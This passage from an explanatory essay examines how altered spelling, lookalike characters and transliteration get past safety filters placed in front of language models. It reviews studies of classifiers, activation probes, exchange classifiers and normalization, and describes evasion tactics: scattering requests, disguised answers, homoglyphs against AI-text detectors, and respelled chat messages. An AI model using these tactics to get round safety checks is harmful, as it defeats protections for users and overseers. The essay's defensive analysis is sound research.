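This may hold mainly for words like the ones they chose, which had at least ten letters. Few long words have the same letters as another word, so context was rarely needed to tell them apart. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) looked for English words that scrambling makes indistinguishable, such as *form* and *from*, in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*. Among nearly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts, they found only 1,372 that share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another word.

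For these few words, context usually shows which candidate is correct. Sperduti and Moreo removed them from 2.6 million sentences and had BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time. However, the rest of each sentence was spelled normally. *BitAbuse* (2025), a paper on restoring visually altered phishing messages, notes that this method has trouble when the neighbouring words are altered too.

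These findings also help explain why Alexander and colleagues succeeded with digits after failing with letters. In *tаble*, the other four letters leave only one common English word. But in "an 8-gallon jug", the neighbouring characters would fit almost any digit, so the model has to rely on something else, and in the best-known version of the puzzle the digit is 8.

### Normalization before the model

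Some software does convert text by a fixed rule before the model gets it. Ghosh and Jyothi define a tokenizer as lossless, so that for any text x,

decode(tokenize(x)) = x.

This is a round-trip test. But a tokenizer may first apply a normalization N, in which case

decode(tokenize(N(x))) = N(x).

If N changes x, the original is lost before the first layer, much as it is when Windows applies best-fit mapping. In the version of BERT that Sperduti and Moreo used, the tokenizer lowercases text and strips accents, so *àdmin* and *admin* become the same tokens and BERT cannot tell them apart.

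Normalization removes different lookalikes depending on its rules. *Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters, such as é written as one code point and é written as e with a combining accent, should look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalents, such as a fullwidth a and an ordinary one, share an abstract meaning but may look different. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a are equivalent in neither sense, because Unicode treats them as different letters. A tokenizer that uses compatibility normalization would therefore convert *table* in fullwidth letters to the plain word but leave the Cyrillic letter in *tаble*, and only the model could then recover the word.

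A simple table of lookalikes could convert the Cyrillic letter too, but it gives the same result in every sentence, so it would also replace the Cyrillic letters in a genuine Russian word. *BitAbuse* compares such a lookup with methods that use context, including the language model GPT-4o mini. When a language model recovers the intended word, the original tokens stay in its input, and the model may still comment on them, as ChatGPT did when it said that some symbols had not displayed correctly.

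### Corrections that nobody requested

Models recover altered text by reading it as something more familiar, which produces errors when the unfamiliar version is the intended one. Alexander and colleagues deleted the word "rational" from their standard question, leaving a claim that the product of a nonzero number and an irrational number is irrational. This is false, because √2 is irrational and √2 × √2 = 2. Models including ChatGPT and Gemini typically called the claim true, put "rational" back without comment and proved the textbook version.

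In another case, the question asked about the product of 7x and y, with a lookalike character in place of the 7. ChatGPT dropped the 7 and gave a proof for x and y. Alexander and colleagues count this result as incorrect. That is strict, since 7x is a nonzero rational number whenever x is, so the same proof applies. Still, ChatGPT answered a different question without saying so.

When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B badly damaged text without telling it to clean the text, in 44.9% of its responses the model wrote a cleaned copy that changed the meaning or left out something important, then tried to solve the problem. This share is approximate because the researchers used Qwen3-30B itself to help sort the responses. Of the responses with a faulty copy, 28% reached the right answer, compared with 33% of those with no copy. When the prompt warned the model about the meaningless characters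 and told it to remove them, the share of faulty copies fell to 17.2%.

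## Input filters in front of a language model

An input filter has the same weakness as Python's escaping in the wget case, because it checks one version of a text and the model may act on another. The more closely recovery resembles best-fit mapping, the more the Windows repairs can help.

### Best-fit mapping and recovery compared

| Question | Best-fit mapping | Recovery by a language model |
|---|---|---|
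| Is there a published table? | Yes, one for each code page | No |
| Does the result depend on context? | No | Often |
| Does it vary by version? | By code page, but the tables stay the same | Yes, widely between models |
| Can anyone list all inputs that yield a given output? | Yes | No |
| Can a programmer switch it off? | Usually | No |
| What changes? | Characters, and often grammar | Meaning |

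Microsoft's tables show what each character will become. A language model contains no such table to publish, so researchers have to test each case. Alexander and colleagues showed the models candidate lookalikes and kept those that people could read but the models could not name. Each test covers only one character and one model, and the model may still treat the character differently inside a sentence.

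Context has no effect on the Windows lookup, but it can affect what a model recovers, as it did with the 8 in the water-jug puzzle. The task also matters. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) rewrote harmful Arabic requests in Arabizi, the Latin letters and digits that many Arabic speakers use online; Hindi requests in ITRANS, a fixed system for writing Devanagari script in ASCII; and English requests in leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the right meaning of an Arabizi request from four options 78.5% of the time. But when it received such requests on their own, it answered or refused only 6% of them, and its other responses were off topic or unusable.

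Microsoft has not changed its best-fit tables for years, so the result of a conversion changes only with the code page or the program. Language models vary much more. The ten models that Bin Safi tested answered or refused between 4% and 88% of Arabizi requests, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its share. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 reached 56%, while the 4-billion-parameter version reached 29%. When an operator upgrades the model behind a filter, results from the old model may therefore no longer apply.

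A programmer can find every character that Windows turns into a slash by searching the code page's table for entries that map to a slash. The equivalent list for a model would have to include lookalikes, typos, added characters, other scripts and words split into pieces, and many entries would work only in some sentences. The earlier formula for counting altered spellings of a word can't be applied here, because nobody knows how many substitutes each letter has.

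Windows programmers can avoid best-fit mapping with a flag, a wide function or a UTF-8 code page, but language models have no equivalent setting. When Tsuji and colleagues tried something close to one, switching off the neurons that respond most to typos, the models lost at least as much accuracy on plain text as on text with typos.

Finally, best-fit mapping can give a program a real quotation mark, which ends an argument regardless of what the surrounding words mean, whereas recovery leaves the characters unchanged and affects only how the model interprets the request. The closest Windows case is "àdmin", where the conversion got past a rule about a word without producing a metacharacter. That kind of case was already harder to repair, even though the programmer had a table of the conversions, which a language model doesn't provide.

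### How filters fare on altered text

Many filters are themselves language models or smaller classifiers, so they can partly recover altered text. They may recover less than the model they protect, or recover something different from the same input.

Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PL-Guard* on 900 Polish texts, 200 of them safe and 700 from 14 categories of harm. They also made a copy of the set with between 1 and 20 random changes per text, such as missing accents, keyboard slips, scanning errors and swapped letters. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. The F1 score for a class combines how many of its texts a classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it names that class. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that calls everything unsafe scores 0.438.

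| Classifier | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the project's own Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Llama Guard 3, as published | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| Llama Guard 3, with the most extra training | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |

The retrained Llama Guard 3 was the best classifier on clean text but lost 12 points on altered text. HerBERT, a much smaller model for Polish, lost about one point. GPT-4.1 did worst of the six, so size and general ability evidently do not guarantee that a filter can handle bad spelling. Adding category definitions to GPT-4.1's instructions raised its score on clean text but lowered its score on altered text to 0.506, not far above the score for calling everything unsafe.

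HerBERT is strong only in Polish. On an English translation of the test, the version with the most training data scored only 0.638. The changes were also random, like typos. An attacker who could try several spellings and keep the one that worked would probably do more damage.

People try several spellings when a filter gives them feedback. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected about 2 million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Roblox had masked forbidden text with hash marks in about 4% of the messages. Kaushik and colleagues then studied 94 users whose messages Roblox had repeatedly masked. These users respelled words, replaced letters, used substitute terms or spread a message over several lines, and some tested one form after another until something got through.

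Here, another player reads the text after the filter, and people also recover altered text. When somebody splits a message, the filter may judge each part separately while the other player reads them together. No part needs to contain anything forbidden, so better spelling correction would not help. The study shows which methods people use but not how often they succeed, because the researchers chose users with a history of masked messages.

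Kaushik and colleagues also needed their own filter to find unsafe conversations. The best of four language models, gpt-oss-120b, found 71% of the unsafe conversations in a hand-labelled sample, but only 31% of those it flagged were unsafe. That is good enough for choosing what a researcher should read, but a chat service that blocked every flagged conversation would block about two harmless ones for each unsafe one. They recommend fixed rules and approximate matching for respelled words, which are fast and need little compute, and reserving language models for harms that emerge over a whole conversation.

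A third kind of classifier detects AI-written text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tested one based on RoBERTa, an older language model. Detection fell from 100% to 59% when lookalikes replaced 20% of the characters, and replacing more had no further effect. Even when lookalikes replaced only 5%, or about 15 characters per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. The initial 100% overstates the detector's accuracy, because the detector also labelled 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written. A stricter threshold removed those false alarms, but the detector then found only 1.2% of the machine-written texts.

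These classifiers have different jobs, so their scores cannot be ranked against each other. Lookalike characters disrupt the statistical pattern of tokens that an authorship detector relies on, but they may preserve the meaning that a safety classifier relies on. Across the tests, a person could usually still read the altered text even when the software performed worse on it.

### Normalizing the text first

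On Windows, a validator can convert the text exactly as the receiving program will, then check the result. The simplest way to approximate this for a language model is to replace known lookalikes and other unusual characters with plain ones before the filter runs.

This works well for the substitutions it covers. Unicode's compatibility normalization, which does not change Cyrillic letters, did not help the RoBERTa detector, which still missed 41% of the altered texts. A table of common lookalikes cut this to 2%. Security products had a similar gap in 2007, when many failed to recognize fullwidth text.

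*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a fuller procedure for another detector of AI-written text. It replaces listed lookalikes, converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to ASCII, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses extra spaces. Running it twice gives the same result as running it once, which avoids the double-decoding problem described earlier. When the developers also normalized the training text, they removed the altered examples the detector could learn from, so they trained the final version on raw text and normalized only the text it classifies.

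*Baszta* (2026) measured how much normalization helped a Polish safety classifier across six kinds of text alteration. Without normalization, the alterations lowered the classifier's average F1 score from 0.496 to 0.405 and changed 8.7% of its verdicts. With normalization, the classifier regained 6.9 of the roughly 9 points it had lost, and only 3.0% of verdicts changed. Lookalike characters no longer had any effect. The developers chose not to restore missing Polish accents, because removing them is a lossy conversion and no fixed rule can determine whether an l is correct or is an ł without its stroke. The classifier also already coped well with missing accents.

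Passing the normalized text to both the filter and the model ensures that they start from the same characters. But normalization can only undo changes that somebody has listed, and the model isn't limited to that list, so it can still recover whatever the normalizer missed. Normalizing the model's copy also exposes honest users to the normalizer's mistakes, such as garbled Russian, or Polish and Vietnamese words without their accents. An operator can avoid this by normalizing only the filter's copy, but then the filter and the model again work on different texts.

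### Restricting the alphabet

Best-fit mapping leaves ASCII unchanged, so a Windows program can avoid the problem by accepting only ASCII. An ASCII-only filter in front of a chatbot would exclude most of the world's languages in their normal spelling, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

A filter that accepted only ASCII would also fail to keep out the rewritten requests in Bin Safi's tests, because ITRANS uses only ASCII, and Arabizi and leetspeak normally do too. It would block harmful requests in Arabic script, which the ten models handled best, refusing 93% on average, but admit the same requests in Arabizi, which they handled worst, refusing 25%.

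A round-trip test seems more promising, but it would reject every message with a typo. In such a test, an operator asks a model to write out the text in standard spelling and rejects the original if the two differ. The changes in the PL-Guard test imitate ordinary human errors, and a chatbot that rejected messages with such errors would be of little use to many people.

### Removing recovery, or isolating the text

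Removing the conversion works well on Windows, but a language model's ability to read altered text seems to be part of its ability to read. Even if developers could remove that ability through training, doing so would make the model less useful to people who misspell words or write Arabic in Latin letters.

Parameterized queries have no good equivalent here either. A database can store a value without acting on its meaning, but a chatbot has to interpret a user's request to answer it. Marking the text as the user's would not make a harmful request harmless, because users are meant to make requests.

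### Classifiers that examine the answer too

The remaining option is a stronger form of the first repair, a validator that reads text much as the model does. One way to do this is to wait until the model starts to answer, because the answer shows how the model interpreted the request.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. People got around it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in disguised language. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, which might look innocent on its own.

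The new "exchange classifier" first checks the request, then evaluates the request and answer together as the model writes the answer. Requests split into scattered pieces often became detectable at this second stage, because the model had begun to put the pieces back together. This follows the old rule to convert first and validate afterwards, with the model doing the conversion.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to look for methods that would work on eight forbidden questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

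| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier version | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system reduces computation with a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model has already computed while processing the text. For a medium-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe examines all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two classifiers' scores.

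The testers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The comparison with the two systems above it is uncertain because their rates are based on only two and five vulnerabilities. The improvement over the earliest version, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, is more convincing. These rates cover every kind of attack, so they do not measure how well the system handles altered spelling specifically.

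Based on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, the system would refuse about 500 in every million requests (0.05%). The first published version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% and increased computation by about 23%.

### Probes of internal activations

Probes look especially suitable for altered text. When a model processes a word split into pieces, its internal numbers (activations) often come to resemble those for the whole word, so a probe in a later layer may have access to the recovered word. A separate filter has to recover the word on its own.

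Google has tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a classifier. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Type of text | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
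| Short attacks, missed | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Known methods of evasion, missed | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole text, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the score of a long prompt. The improved probe bases its score on the most suspicious short stretch. It performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash overall at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed twice as many of the attacks written as stories. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by using the probe alone when its score was clear and sending the remaining prompts to the language model. This combination had a slightly lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

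Developers set the thresholds of input filters to tolerate missed attacks much more readily than false alarms on ordinary prompts, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many people. A check for quotation marks avoids this compromise because it can block every quotation mark without guessing anyone's intent.

A probe can also be more fragile than the model it examines. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that trivial changes to a text, such as typos, capital letters and final punctuation, could disrupt probes that use the activations at only one position. After training on altered text, these probes did better, detecting between 93.8% and 98.0% of harmful texts with a single kind of alteration, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Probes that weigh or search many positions were less affected even without this training. A probe with access to a model's activations may therefore still interpret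 them differently from the rest of the model.

### When the filter and the model make the same mistake

Even a filter that read text exactly as the model does might misjudge the same requests as the model. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the purpose of each request the same. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries.

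Filters matter most for the requests that a model will answer. Karne tested four text classifiers and three activation monitors, which use the model's internal activations, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the text classifiers caught 4% to 55% and the activation monitors caught 21% to 24%. All seven did better on requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. Softer wording weakened both the internal signs of harm in the model and a monitor that relies on those signs.

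Combining all seven monitors worked less well than using the best one alone. At the same overall false-alarm rate, the combination let through 184 of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, while the best single monitor let through 153. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with combinations, and found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers. Their classifiers covered a narrow subject and could examine the model's answer, which may explain the difference.

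Retraining a filter helped more than combining filters. After Karne retrained one text classifier on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, it caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%. The results for typos and probes suggest that retraining might also help with altered spelling. An ideal filter would recover everything that the model recovers, but classify the result as harmful or harmless independently of the model.

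*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that no method can recover without a certain amount of computation. If a prompt contains such a puzzle, a slow model can solve it and follow the hidden instructions, but a faster filter cannot detect them.

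Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way. Ordinary misspellings are also unlike time-lock puzzles, and HerBERT's results show that a small classifier can handle many of them. Still, the proof is a reason not to assume that a filter using less compute than the model can always predict how the model will interpret a text. The proof covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out probes.

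### Refusal after recovery

The analogy with Windows is weakest after the conversion. A command parser such as Wget's acts on a new option without checking whether it is harmful. A model that recovers a harmful request from altered text can recognize it as harmful and refuse, which adds a second check after the conversion. If models reliably refused the harmful requests they recovered, altered text would get past the filter but the attack would still fail.

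Bin Safi tested this directly by giving each of ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, 200 harmful requests in six written forms. The table shows the models' average responses in per cent.

| Written form | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Arabizi | 25.4 | 64.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
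| Hindi in ITRANS | 31.8 | 57.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| English | 98.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| English in leetspeak | 47.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Refusals fell sharply, but the models mostly wrote about something else instead of giving harmful answers. Only 1.0% of the 12,000 responses contained specific, usable harmful content, and the share never exceeded 4.5% for any model on any rewritten form. Counting every missing refusal as a successful attack would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

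The models could usually identify what the requests meant, despite their off-topic answers. Bin Safi had them choose the meaning of a request from four similar options and took the choice from the probabilities of the answer letters, so that a refusal could not affect the result. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and rewriting where the test was valid, the models chose correctly more than 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

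The models refused only 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they could identify and 8.1% of the others, though they did not necessarily answer the requests they did not refuse. They identified meanings by choosing from a list, which is easier than working out a meaning unaided, and a model that can identify a meaning when asked may not do so in the course of a normal reply.

Bin Safi asked five models to convert each request back to its normal script, then respond to their own version. This raised refusals in eleven of fifteen combinations of model and rewriting. Gemma 3 4B refused 86% of the ITRANS requests, up from 34%, compared with 100% in Devanagari. The gains were much smaller for Arabizi, which has no fixed spelling and which the models often converted wrongly. This method applies the same repair as before, checking the converted text, and its success depends on how well the model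 converts.

Larger models may need the safeguard more, because they can do more with the text they recover. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the experiment, refused the highest share of Arabizi requests (74%) but also had the highest share of specific harmful answers (4.0%). Bin Safi did not test the leading commercial models, which are probably better at both reading and answering such text.

A model's refusals depend partly on a direction in its activations, which researchers calculate by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Removing the Arabic direction from Gemma 2 9B reversed all 17 of the Arabizi refusals that Bin Safi examined. Removing the English direction reversed only 12 of 41 refusals in leetspeak, which the model read much better than Arabizi. Leetspeak refusals therefore seem to depend partly on something else, so good behaviour on plain English does not guarantee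 the same behaviour on altered English.

Altered text can also make a successful attack less useful. Windows runs a smuggled option as it would any other, but a model may reason worse when it has to decode a request or disguise its answer. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such methods on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that another method might reduce accuracy less.

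A language model may not reliably refuse harmful requests even when they are spelled plainly. In Karne's experiment, the requests contained no odd characters, but Gemma 4 31B answered more than half of them when they were worded indirectly. Two automated graders agreed that it gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests it had refused when they were worded bluntly.
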